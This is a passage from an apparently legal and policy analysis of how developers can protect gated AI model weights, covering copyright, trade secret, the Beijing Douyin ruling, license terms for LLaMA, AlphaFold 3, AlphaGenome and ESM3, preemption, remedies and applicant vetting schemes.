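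A patent can be enforced against people who never agreed to a license, and it doesn't depend on secrecy, but patents are a poor fit for weights. An application normally becomes public after 18 months, and US patent law excludes abstract ideas. A patent might cover a new training method or network design, but getting one for a particular set of trained weights would be much harder.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

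The EU's 1996 Database Directive created a right that the United States lacks. It protects a database whose maker has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, even if the database is not creative. The right lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from extracting a substantial part of the contents. It appears at first to fit model weights, which are a large set of numbers and expensive to produce.

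The EU's database right probably doesn't cover weights. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight, unlike an entry in a phone book, means nothing without the others. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice also held that only investment in collecting existing data counts, not investment in creating it, and training creates the weights. The right is also limited to makers based in the EU, which would exclude many American and British developers.

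Ordinary copyright doesn't look much more promising in Europe. Schönherr doubts that designing a network involves enough creative freedom for the design to qualify, because technical requirements dictate so much of it, and notes that the training program rather than the developer sets the weights.

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 seems to solve the authorship problem. Under the Act, a literary or artistic work can have copyright even if a computer generated it without a human author. The law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. A company that designs and pays for a training run has a good claim to be that person.

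But the weights would still have to be original and count as a literary work, perhaps as a table or a computer program. British courts adopted an EU test that requires an original work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to apply to a work that by definition has no human author. The government has also consulted on abolishing the rule. A developer could include such a claim in a British lawsuit, but designing a release around it would be risky.

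### The Beijing ruling

A Chinese court has protected a model's weights without relying on copyright. The Supreme People's Court included the case in a list of exemplary rulings in September 2025, and *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (National Law Review, 2025) provides an English version of the summary.

On June 15, 2020, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched a filter that turned users into cartoon characters. The company had trained the model behind the filter on artists' drawings paired with data from real people. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a very similar filter to its app, B612. Douyin's owner sued for more than 5 million yuan, saying that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and parameters.

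*科技法治典型案例集* ("Typical Cases on Technology and the Rule of Law"), an official collection from Beijing's Communist Party office for law-based governance, describes the technical evidence. Experts compared the two models and found close matches in their structure, in the data in their layers and even in the flaws in the cartoons they produced. Yiruike said that an outside firm had developed its model independently, but could not produce records of the training. The trial court inferred that Yiruike had used Douyin's model, and awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

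The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on March 31, 2025. It protected the model under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not under copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Douyin's investment had given it a competitive advantage, and Yiruike had taken that advantage without doing the work. Cao's *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation* (2026), published in China Daily, reports that the court included the case among ten significant rulings it publicized in April 2026.

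The ruling helps most against companies. The court relied on the two apps offering similar filters to overlapping users, which meant one could take business from the other. A student running leaked weights at home would not be competing with anyone. The Beijing casebook also warns judges against treating unfair-competition law as a solution for every new technology, and says they should allow similarities that result from public research or genuine improvements.

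Another case in the same collection suggests that this protection could outlast a leak. A company had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech for training AI and published 200 hours under an open license. A data company then offered those 200 hours on its own website, partly to attract new members. The Beijing Internet Court held that the recordings were not a copyrighted compilation and, because their owner had made them public, were not a trade secret either. It still found unfair competition, taking into account whether the defendant had followed the license, and awarded 100,000 yuan plus 2,300 yuan in costs. A Chinese court might rule similarly against a company that built a product on leaked academic-only weights, although no reported case has tested this.

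### Whether weights contain copies of other people's work

Courts in Munich and London have ruled on whether model weights contain copies of the works used in training. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a Munich court found that OpenAI's model had memorized song lyrics, because prompts could reproduce them. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy without proof that it stored the works, a decision that was on appeal in February 2026. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) reports a further preliminary ruling in Munich in July, in a case against the music generator Suno. These rulings don't determine who owns the weights. Someone who photocopies a novel, for example, gets no copyright in the photocopy. Even if a model contains no one else's work, its weights may be too functional, or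 have too little human input, for the developer to own them. The Munich approach could even hurt a developer that gates its weights, because each copy it sends to an approved researcher might infringe a songwriter's rights.

### How the rights compare

The table includes contract for comparison. "Survives a leak" means the developer could still enforce the right against people who obtained the file after it became public.

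| Right | Does it probably cover weights? | Whom does it bind? | Does it survive a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright in the weights | Probably not, especially for biological models; no court appears to have ruled | Everyone | Yes, if it exists |
| Copyright in the code | No, only the software that runs the model | Everyone | Yes, but users can often replace the code |
| US trade secret | Yes, if recipients must keep the weights secret and the developer takes reasonable care | People who use improper means or breach a duty, and others who know or should know of it | Only briefly, until the file has spread widely; the leaker remains liable |
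| EU database right | Probably not | Everyone in the EU | Yes, if it exists |
| UK copyright in computer-generated works | Uncertain | Everyone in the UK | Yes, if it exists |
| Chinese unfair-competition law | Yes, on the Beijing ruling | Mainly businesses that compete with the developer | Possibly |
| Contract | It can, whether or not anyone owns the weights | Only those who agreed | No, except against people who had agreed to the terms |

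## Writing terms that bind the recipient

A developer can use a contract to restrict what people do with its weights, even if it owns no rights in them. No applicant is entitled to the file, so the developer can ask for promises in exchange for sending it, and US law treats that exchange as enough for a contract. But the wording matters more than in an ordinary software license, because if the contract has a gap, the developer may have no copyright to fall back on.

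### How a click becomes a contract

The developer must show that the recipient agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley describe how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sorted online agreements in 2025. A website has an enforceable contract if it makes users press a button or tick a box to accept its terms, but not if it merely posts the terms and claims that every visitor has accepted them. The result is less predictable when a notice beside the sign-in button says that anyone who continues accepts the terms.

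The licenses for LLaMA, AlphaGenome and the small ESM3 model treat using the model as acceptance of the terms, even if the user hasn't clicked anything. That wording would be most useful against people who got their copy from someone else, but it is also weakest against them because they may never have seen the terms. Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly re-upload models with the license terms changed or missing.

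Changing the terms later raises the same problem. Google can amend the AlphaGenome terms by posting a new version, which usually takes effect after 14 days, and a recipient who disagrees must stop using the model. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) that customers don't have to keep checking a website for new terms. Google would be safer emailing every recipient and asking them to accept again. By contrast, no change to the LLaMA license was binding unless both sides signed it.

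### Whether a student can bind a university

Developers generally want the university as the other party to the license, because it has money, a reputation to protect and some control over its researchers. Google DeepMind tries to achieve this with one sentence in its AlphaGenome terms, in which users confirm that they are "authorized either explicitly or implicitly" to accept the terms and are doing so on behalf of their organization.

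Under US agency law, a person can bind an organization if it actually authorized them, or if its own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe that it had. A student's own claim to have authority isn't enough, even if the license terms include that claim. A university email address shows that someone belongs to the university, but not that they may sign its contracts, a power many universities reserve for a few officers. A doctoral student who accepts the AlphaGenome terms therefore probably doesn't bind the university. A professor who runs a laboratory has a better claim to implied authority over routine research tools, but the university could still dispute it.

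The developer could still sue the student for wrongly claiming authority, though few students could pay much. The university might also become bound later, for example if its officers learned of the terms and kept using the weights.

The AlphaGenome terms are also inconsistent about individuals. One clause lets individuals use the model for non-commercial purposes, but the opening requires every user to confirm that they are acting for an organization, which an independent researcher can't truthfully do. The LLaMA license handled this better by defining the licensee as either the individual or the employer, and it barred anyone without authority to bind an employer from accepting on its behalf.

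AlphaFold 3's terms do not make clear who the recipient is. Google DeepMind's request form allows people to share the weights within their organization. But both the form and Google DeepMind's instructions for running the model limit use to people who received the weights directly from Google. A copy from a colleague would not qualify unless the organization as a whole counts as the recipient.

Universities have handled the terms of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 differently. Monash University's guide tells users to obtain their own weights, to make sure they understand the legal limits. Boston University tells people who want to run the model on its computing cluster to read the terms. ICER, Michigan State University's research computing institute, lets users either request a personal copy from Google or acknowledge the terms and use an institutional copy, according to its *AlphaFold3* guide.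 Because Michigan State requires users of the institutional copy to acknowledge the terms, it would find it hard to deny that it had agreed to them itself.

A developer can avoid the problem by having the university's contracts office sign the license and each user accept it personally. The university is then responsible for its people, and the developer also has a claim against any individual who leaks the file.

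### Four licenses compared

*Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, notes that licenses for downloadable weights are increasingly custom-written. The table compares four of these licenses. The ESM3 column describes EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, which covered the small model before Biohub moved it to the MIT license.

| Term | LLaMA (2023) | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaGenome (December 2025) | ESM3, small version |
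|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People Meta approves, for non-commercial research | People at non-commercial organizations, if Google approves them | Individuals and non-commercial organizations, plus journalists | Individuals and non-commercial organizations |
| Sharing the weights | Allowed for non-commercial research, with a copy of the license | Only within the organization | Allowed for non-commercial use, with the terms and a notice file | Allowed for non-commercial use, with a copy of the license |
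| Modified and imitation models | Covers "derivative works" but doesn't define them | Form bans training similar models on the output | Covers modified weights and models trained to imitate AlphaGenome | Covers changes that are "an original work of authorship"; bans training similar models on the output |
| Deletion when the license ends | Not required | Left to the full terms of use | Immediate, for all copies, if Google ends the license | Not required |
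| Governing law | California, with suits in San Mateo County | Left to the full terms of use | California, with suits in Santa Clara County; exceptions for some public bodies | New York; no court named |
| Remedies listed | Automatic termination; recipient covers Meta's losses from legal claims | Left to the full terms of use | Termination; recipient covers Google's losses from others' claims; court orders without proof of actual damages | None |

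Three of the four licenses rely on a flow-down clause, which allows sharing if the next holder gets the same terms. The developer must therefore rely on people it didn't choose to pass the terms along. Suppose Ana downloads AlphaGenome and passes it to Ben with the required notice, but Ben passes it to Carla without one. Google can't sue Ana, who followed the terms, or Carla, who never agreed to them. It can sue Ben only if it can show that he accepted the terms, even though he never clicked a button on Google's page. A developer could prevent this by making every new holder register with it before receiving a copy, but that amounts to a request gate.

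AlphaGenome's terms may even allow a recipient to post the weights publicly. A recipient who shares them privately has to make sure that the next holder is non-commercial, but the clause does not require this check for public distribution. The ban on sharing with companies also exempts material that reaches them indirectly through an "open source release." Someone who uploaded the weights to a public site with Google's terms attached could reasonably argue that the license permitted it. The AlphaFold 3 rule is much easier to enforce, because a copy outside the recipient's organization is evidence of a breach whatever its holder is doing with it.

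### Four hard cases

Suppose a professor uses AlphaFold 3 in her university laboratory and also owns part of a drug company. Google lets her use the weights for university research as long as she isn't acting on behalf of a company. Running the company's molecules on the university's copy would clearly breach those terms. It is less clear whether she would also breach them by making a prediction for a paper if the company later benefits from it.

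AlphaGenome's terms allow its output to reach a company indirectly through a scientific publication, but researchers must not let others use the output commercially. Google would struggle to prove which prediction led to which of the company's decisions. A developer could make such links easier to prove by asking applicants to declare their outside interests and to keep company work on separate accounts. Monash recommends legal advice for any AlphaFold 3 project that has, or may have, commercial interests.

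EvolutionaryScale's license avoids some of these questions by forbidding anyone, even at a university, from using the model or its output to discover or develop a drug. A breach is easier to recognize than under a general ban on commercial use, but the rule also stops academic scientists from using the model to look for treatments that no company wants to develop.

Company funding doesn't automatically make a project commercial under any of these licenses. Google's terms for both models ban research "on behalf of commercial organizations," so whether a project is allowed depends on what the company gets in return. An unrestricted gift to a laboratory is probably acceptable, but a contract that lets the sponsor choose the proteins and see the results first probably isn't. AlphaGenome's terms also forbid any use that would give a company rights in the weights, the output or anything derived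 from them. Many sponsored research agreements give the sponsor an option to license the results, which could put the laboratory in breach before it runs any predictions. The LLaMA license did not define "non-commercial research," so Meta and the recipient could each have argued for their own reading.

Whether a graduate who leaves for a job in industry can keep the weights depends on who the recipient was. LLaMA's license could be personal to the student and did not require deletion, so a former student working for a company could have kept the file on a home computer if they used it only for non-commercial research. AlphaGenome's terms require deletion only if Google ends the license, which doesn't happen automatically when someone leaves a university. The AlphaFold 3 rule is stricter, since a copy that leaves with the graduate is no longer within the organization. A better clause would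 end the right to use the weights on the day the person's affiliation ends and require written confirmation of deletion within, say, 30 days. The university would also have to tell the developer about departures so that the developer knows when to ask for confirmation.

A license should define what it protects clearly enough to cover fine-tuned copies, which recipients have trained further on their own data. AlphaGenome's definition is the broadest. It covers modified weights, anything based on them, and any model trained to behave like AlphaGenome by transferring its patterns or output. It would probably also cover the small update files that LLaMA's users exchanged. ESM3's license counts a modification as a derivative work only if it is "an original work of authorship." If nobody authored the numbers that training produces, a fine-tuned ESM3 may not meet that definition. EvolutionaryScale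 could reply that the license also covers copies of the model "with or without modifications," but a recipient who shared only an update file could still dispute that. Developers would do better to avoid copyright's vocabulary and cover any file that helps someone reconstruct or imitate the model.

### Which promises copyright law may override

A recipient in the United States may have a defense even if the contract is clear and they broke it. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to a copyright owner's rights, such as the rights to copy, distribute and adapt a work. Because contract law is state law, a recipient who breaks a promise not to copy the weights can argue that the developer's contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim and is therefore overridden.

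The preemption defense can work even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. Henderson and Lemley explain that most courts apply preemption to facts, processes and other material that Congress left unprotected. Otherwise, companies could use contracts to restrict what Congress left free for everyone. One exception is *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Copyright Act did not preempt a claim over stolen ideas because copyright doesn't cover ideas. Henderson and Lemley think the decision was wrong.

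Most courts ask whether the state-law claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a promise is enough.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM whose license allowed only non-commercial use, and then sold access to the listings online. Under *Feist*, the listings probably had no copyright, but the Seventh Circuit still enforced the license. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract restricts only the people who made it, while copyright restricts everyone. Many courts have followed this approach, under which copyright law almost never overrides a contract.

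*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) reached the opposite result. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms forbade copying the transcriptions. It accused Google of obtaining them through another company and displaying them in search results. Genius didn't own the copyright to the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract instead of infringement. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. Henderson and Lemley report that the Sixth Circuit and perhaps the Ninth also reject the *ProCD* approach.

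A federal trial judge in California, William Alsup, used a different theory in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X, whose terms prohibited this. Alsup concluded that enforcing those terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. X didn't own its users' posts, but its terms would have let it exclude others from them and would have prevented anyone from relying on fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying.

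The table gives predictions of how these approaches would apply to the promises a developer might put in a license for weights. No court has yet applied them to such promises.

| Promise | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Courts that follow *ML Genius* |
|---|---|---|
| Not to copy or share the weights | Probably enforceable | At serious risk |
| To use them only for non-commercial work | Probably enforceable | Uncertain, and at risk if the forbidden use is itself copying |
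| Not to train a competing model | Probably enforceable, though a court might balk at the effect on competition | At serious risk |
| To keep the weights confidential | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable |
| To pay a stated fee for commercial use | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable, with some doubt in the Second Circuit |

The promise not to pass the file on, which matters most to a gated release, is therefore among the most vulnerable. A limit on use is safer because copyright doesn't give an owner a general right to control what people do with a copy. Alsup's approach could still threaten a non-commercial limit. Henderson and Lemley point out that such a limit excludes competitors at any price, whereas a developer that only wanted payment could ask for it.

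A developer can reduce the risk by writing the ban on sharing as a duty of confidentiality. The Second Circuit said in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) that breach of such a duty can supply the extra element that saves a trade secret claim. But the clause is unconvincing if the license also lets recipients pass copies to other laboratories, as AlphaGenome's does.

Gated releases also have an advantage over the websites in these cases because the developer sends the model file only to people it has approved, whereas Genius and X displayed their material to the public. Alsup contrasted the standard terms X imposed on hundreds of millions of users with an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties," which he said was not his concern. A license that a university's lawyers have read and signed looks much more like that kind of contract than terms anyone can accept by ticking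 a box.

The choice of court may matter more here than the choice of governing law, because preemption is a federal question and federal courts follow their own circuit's precedents on it. Suits over LLaMA or AlphaGenome would normally go to California, where the Ninth Circuit's position is unclear. EvolutionaryScale chose New York law but named no court, so it could have looked for a more favorable circuit than the Second, though the recipient's location would have limited its options.

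### What a developer can win

Contract damages normally put the developer where it would have been if the recipient had kept the promise. If the license was free, the developer lost no fee from the recipient, so its loss is more likely to be a commercial license it failed to sell because a company got a free copy. It would have to prove that a particular company would have paid for a license if this recipient hadn't breached. A developer that doesn't sell licenses has no price from which to calculate a loss. If it gated the weights for safety, most of the harm from a leak would fall on other people, and it can't recover their losses.

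A licensor that doesn't own the weights could have more trouble proving damages. According to Henderson and Lemley, the court in *X Corp.* held that the platform couldn't show an injury from the copying of public posts because it didn't claim to own them. They expect AI companies to have similar trouble proving damages when someone misuses a model's output.

Agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach, which lawyers call liquidated damages, would avoid much of this difficulty because the developer would have to prove only the breach. US courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a punishment. Suppose a developer sells commercial licenses for $200,000 and estimates a one-in-four chance of losing a sale for each company that gets an unauthorized copy. It could defend an agreed sum of $50,000 per company. A $10 million sum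 for a graduate student would probably be unenforceable. Under California law, which governs the LLaMA and AlphaGenome licenses, the person challenging the sum generally has to show that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract.

The LLaMA, AlphaGenome and ESM3 licenses do not include an agreed sum. This may be partly because universities would object to one, and a developer that wants thousands of researchers to use its model has little reason to deter them. A fee for commercial use might be easier to accept, because a laboratory that complies with the license will never owe it. The fee would also give the developer a price to claim, and courts are less likely to find that copyright law preempts a promise to pay.

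Before a file has spread, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) is more useful than money. It could require a recipient to stop sharing the weights, delete extra copies and name everyone who received a copy. The AlphaGenome terms let Google seek an injunction against an actual or threatened breach without proving actual damages. That wording helps, but judges still decide whether to grant the injunction. In federal court, the developer normally has to show that it faces harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favors an order, and that the order wouldn't harm the public interest. The difficulty of measuring the loss helps the developer show that money can't repair the harm.

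Google's AlphaGenome terms also cover leaks discovered years later. Either side can sue until the normal legal deadline or until two years after it knew, or should have known, about the breach, whichever is later.

A developer may still decide that suing isn't worth it. Each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so a case over a free license could cost far more than it recovers unless the contract makes the loser pay. Henderson and Lemley add that many AI companies trained their models on data they took from websites, sometimes against the sites' terms. If such a company sued to enforce its own terms, a win might strengthen contracts that others could use against it, and a loss might expand preemption. Google would be in a particularly awkward position because it won *ML Genius* with the preemption argument that a recipient of its weights would use.

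### Contracts with public universities

State universities are often legally part of the state, which makes them harder to sue than private ones. The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution generally protects states from private claims for damages in federal court. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the Supreme Court held that private parties can't sue a state in another state's courts either, unless it consents. So a California developer would normally have to bring a claim against Michigan State in Michigan.

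Most states allow some contract claims against themselves, under conditions they set. Michigan sends these claims to its Court of Claims and generally requires notice within a year, which could be a problem if a leak took longer to surface. Some states require a written contract signed by an authorized official, so a student's click to accept a license is even less useful against a public university than against a private one.

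Google's AlphaGenome terms make several concessions to public bodies. If someone uses the model on behalf of a government organization outside the US federal government, the terms don't specify which law or courts apply. They don't define "government organization," but a state university could reasonably claim to be one. Recipients must cover Google's costs if their misuse leads someone else to sue Google, unless they are legally exempt. Many public universities are exempt because state law forbids them to take on such open-ended liabilities.

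Federal courts also generally can't order state officials to obey state law, including contract law. They can order officials to stop violating federal law, so a developer that has kept its weights secret may be able to get an order under the federal trade secret statute when it couldn't get one under the contract. The developer can also sue a researcher who personally accepted the license and leaked the weights, since the university's immunity doesn't normally cover an individual's own promises. This is a strong reason to have both the researcher and the university accept the terms.

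### Bans on sharing and signed agreements

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) report *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the most specific advice on matching license terms to a model's danger. It sorts models into four risk levels and describes an open-source license, such as the MIT license, as suitable for level 1. At level 2, the license should allow sharing only with identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, it should forbid any further sharing, and the report suggests that developers could also require a signature instead of a click, or keep the weights in a protected environment that prevents downloads. The report also recommends considering terms that forbid recipients from removing built-in safeguards.

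Banning all further sharing makes sense for a dangerous model because it makes a breach easy to recognize. The level 2 rule is harder to apply because each recipient must decide whether the next person is legitimate. A busy laboratory lacks the training to do that well and has little incentive to try.

A developer gains a lot if the university's contracts office signs the license. The university then can't easily deny that it agreed, and the license looks more like a negotiated contract if a court considers preemption. Someone with legal training is also more likely to read the terms before the weights arrive. Having a student sign a form instead of ticking a box adds little, because US law generally gives an electronic acceptance the same force as a signature on paper.

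Current licenses do not follow NTI's scale. Its example of a level 1 model is trained on protein sequences and structures and predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. That closely matches AlphaFold 3, whose license has the strictest sharing rule of the four. Carter and Butchello did not assign AlphaFold 3 a level, and a full assessment might rate it higher. But the mismatch fits the evidence that Google restricted the model mainly for commercial reasons.

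Signed agreements also take time and money to arrange. A university's lawyers may take weeks to approve a contract, whereas Google aims to answer AlphaFold 3 requests within days. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders in six case studies of managed access. The smaller organizations reported paying legal fees for licensing agreements, and several interviewees wanted standard licenses or templates, which do not yet exist for biological AI models. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for templates suited to each risk level. A shared template would let a university's lawyers review the terms once and then approve each new model's agreement quickly.

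## Checking who is asking

A license can limit the weights to academics, but the developer still has to decide whether each applicant is one. A check can try to establish four things:

- identity: the applicant is the person named on the form
- affiliation: they belong to the organization they name
- purpose: they want the model for work that the license allows
- security: they can keep the file away from other people

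An applicant can pass some of these checks and fail others. A doctoral student may give her real name and university and propose a sensible project, but keep the weights in a folder that forty colleagues can open. Meta may have had the correct identity and affiliation for the man who built BasedGPT on LLaMA without knowing anything useful about his purpose.

### Two gates in use

Applicants for the AlphaFold 3 weights give Google DeepMind their name, country of residence and organizational email address, and the name, country and website of their non-commercial organization. If the organization has no website, they can point to another public page that confirms it exists, such as an official company listing. Google then decides at its discretion and aims to reply within three business days.

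These answers help Google check the applicant's identity and affiliation. They don't cover the applicant's project or where the applicant will store the file, so for purpose and security, Google mostly relies on the applicant's promise to follow the terms.

Applicants also give the address of a Google account, which can be a personal Gmail account, and use it to download the weights. The organizational address shows where they worked when they applied, but they may keep the Google account after changing jobs. Google keeps its record of the request and download even if they delete the account.

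A developer without Google's resources can use Hugging Face's built-in gate. According to *Gated models*, the platform's guide for developers, approval is automatic by default, so anyone who agrees to share their username and email address gets the files at once. The developer can switch to manual approval and review each request, and can also add questions using text boxes, checkboxes, dates, a list of countries or a menu of intended uses.

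The developer can download a report listing each applicant's username, name, email address, request status, and the times of the request and the decision. The name is taken from the applicant's Hugging Face account. Hugging Face passes on what applicants enter and leaves any checking to the developer. A developer that wants stricter checks can run them on its own website and use a script to approve people on Hugging Face, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2.

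Some of the settings are easy to get wrong. Members of the developer's own organization on Hugging Face can skip the request unless the developer turns on a separate option. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a feature for paying organizations that lets one approval cover a whole set of models, including any the developer adds later. This saves time if the models are equally sensitive, but if the developer adds a more dangerous one, everyone already approved can download it too.

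Gated models still account for a small share of open-model downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, weighting them by downloads. In 2025, models that required users to accept conditions made up 2.4% of downloads, and those that also required them to share information made up 1.2%. Both shares were close to zero through 2022. The figures don't separate automatic from manual approval, so they don't show how often a person reviewed the request.

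### NTI's checks at each risk level

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for biological models sets out which checks to make before releasing weights. Carter and Butchello add new checks at each risk level and keep those from the levels below.

| Risk level | Example of a model | Who may have the weights | Checks added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | None |
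| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Automated check of an email address or phone number. Affiliation, using an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. A website or other public information if the institution is unfamiliar |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the model | Phone call, video call or government-issued ID. Evidence of scientific work, such as publications, conferences, an ORCID (a researcher's ID number) or an employer with a relevant mission; failing these, a reasonable explanation. A training module on preventing misuse, if one exists |
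| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the model | Project plans, using grant documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or contact with someone else at the institution who knows the project |

Level 2 mainly tests affiliation, level 3 adds a serious test of identity, and level 4 is the first to test purpose closely. None of the checks tests whether the applicant can keep the file safe. The training module covers misuse of the model, not computer security. The applicant's security matters much less if the developer keeps the weights in a protected environment that blocks downloads.

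A developer that sends out model weights could at least ask where the applicant will store them, who else will have access, and whether logging in takes more than a password. The answers would be hard to verify, but some applicants would realize they had no good answer. For the most dangerous models, computing staff at the applicant's university could confirm the arrangements.

AlphaFold 3's form roughly corresponds to level 2. Carter and Butchello present their list as guidance and accept that decisions will depend on reviewers' good-faith judgment. Many of their interviewees thought level 2 checks could reduce risk without burdening users much, since scientists already go through similar registration elsewhere.

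The framework relaxes the checks by one level if people use the model through an API without receiving the weights. Anyone could then use a level 2 model, and a level 4 model would need only the level 3 checks. This makes sense because a developer can't refuse someone access after sending them the weights.

### Letting universities vouch for their researchers

A developer in California can't easily judge whether a postdoctoral researcher in Lyon is trustworthy, but her institute has interviewed her, employs her and can discipline her. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose using the institute's knowledge of her. Two of them had earlier written the workshop paper that called for restricted release of advanced biological models. The new scheme is modeled on banks' "know your customer" rules, which require them to verify who their customers are and then monitor their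 transactions for signs of crime.

Under their proposal, a researcher applies through her institution instead of directly to the host (whoever runs the model). The institution confirms her identity and role, considers what she wants to do, and vouches for her. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts. When deciding which to trust, it might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is subject to oversight, or a good record with earlier requests, and it would require more for a more dangerous model. An institution can also sponsor a visiting or independent researcher if it takes responsibility for them.

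The host refuses anyone on certain US government lists, such as the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. It also refuses people convicted of biological weapons offenses.

Once a researcher has access, the host screens the outputs she generates and looks for unusual patterns over time. Feldman and colleagues give the example of two users who generate sequences resembling viral proteins. A reviewer would let the first continue if she had said she was developing a flu vaccine, but the second would face a closer review if he had said he was studying mitochondrial genomes, because the sequences wouldn't match that purpose. A person, not software, would decide whether to suspend anyone.

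A user who breaks the rules would lose access, and an institution that keeps vouching for such users could lose access for everyone it employs. Hosts would also share their exclusion lists, so that a researcher banned by one host couldn't move to another. This would give universities a reason to vouch carefully, since losing access to every major model would hurt them far more than losing access to one.

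Much of this fails once someone has downloaded the weights.

| Part of the proposal | If the host keeps the weights | If the researcher downloads them |
|---|---|---|
| An institution vouches for the researcher | Works, and the institution can withdraw its support later | Works before the download; withdrawing support later doesn't remove the file |
| Hosts refuse people on exclusion lists | Blocks current and future use | Blocks future downloads only |
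| The host screens outputs | Works, within the limits of the screening tools | Fails, because the host never sees them |
| The host watches for unusual behavior | Works | Fails |
| The host revokes access | Takes effect at once | Leaves existing copies running |

Feldman and colleagues say their framework requires keeping biological models from becoming open source, but a request-gated release can still use the vouching and the lists. A shared exclusion list might be the most useful part for the developer of a gated model, because a laboratory that leaks one set of weights could be denied access to later ones. Denying access is easier than suing over a free license, though the threat is weak against someone who is leaving academic research anyway.

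Feldman and colleagues count corporate research departments among the institutions that can vouch for people. Developers would have to change this for an academic-only license, which excludes those departments.

The proposal assumes that universities will vouch carefully, but a research office that wants its professors to have the latest tools, and knows little about protein models, may approve almost everyone who asks. Universities already follow a stricter system for the most dangerous pathogens. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories register with the government, name a responsible official and control who gets access, while the Justice Department carries out security assessments. A voluntary scheme for AI models would lack that program's force of federal law.

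Shared lists could also spread mistakes. If one host wrongly bans a researcher, every other host may refuse her too. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and the time limits for reviews to whoever adopts the framework. Adopters should probably settle those details before the system starts, because it can shut someone out of a whole field.

### How the checks fail

#### Stolen university accounts

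An email check shows that someone controls an address, but that person may not be its rightful owner. The FBI's *Compromised US Academic Credentials Identified Across Various Public and Dark Web Forums* (May 2022) warned universities that criminals were selling their users' logins. It described one collection, found a year earlier, of more than 36,000 email and password pairs for .edu addresses, some of which may have been duplicates.

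The problem seems to have grown since then, at least in Britain. Jisc, which runs the network that connects UK universities, found more than 144,000 username and password pairs for education and research accounts in the 12 months to June 2026. According to Jisc's *Threat intelligence reveals increase in compromised credentials on the dark web*, the monthly count ranged from 3,500 to 26,300, and the trend roughly tripled. Jisc counts passwords it finds on criminal sites, so some may no longer work, and better searching could account for part of the rise.

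Criminals also use these accounts. Times Higher Education's *Cyberattacks against universities becoming ‘more prevalent’* reports on a British government survey from late 2025. Among the colleges and universities that had identified a breach or attack, 23% said someone had used compromised accounts or systems for illicit purposes.

A US criminal case shows how stolen accounts can defeat an academic-only license. *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) announced charges in August 2026 against members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. According to *8,000 Professor Accounts Hacked* (Farrington, 2026), the indictment alleges that they broke into about 8,000 professors' accounts, 3,768 of them American. A related business allegedly sold access to the accounts so that its customers could use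 university libraries. The libraries had paid for journals and databases under licenses that covered their own staff and students, and the publishers' systems would have identified the customers as professors.

These are allegations, and the defendants are believed to be in Iran, where the US cannot bring them to trial. The break-ins date from 2013 to 2017, according to Al-Monitor's *DOJ unseals new charges against 17 hackers Iran backed campaign* (2026), and many universities have since tightened their logins. Still, people allegedly built a business on reselling access to journal articles, which are each worth much less than a set of expensive weights.

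An outsider with a professor's password would find it harder to pass NTI's level 3 video call, and harder still if the developer also phoned one of the professor's colleagues on a number from the university's website. Universities can reduce the risk for every developer at once by requiring a second proof of identity at login, which the FBI recommends.

#### Institutions the reviewer has never heard of

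A reviewer who recognizes Stanford can approve a Stanford address in seconds. For an unfamiliar institute, a website or company listing shows that somebody registered an organization, but not whether it does research or who funds it. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced government could set up front institutions, and that their scheme works better against individuals acting alone.

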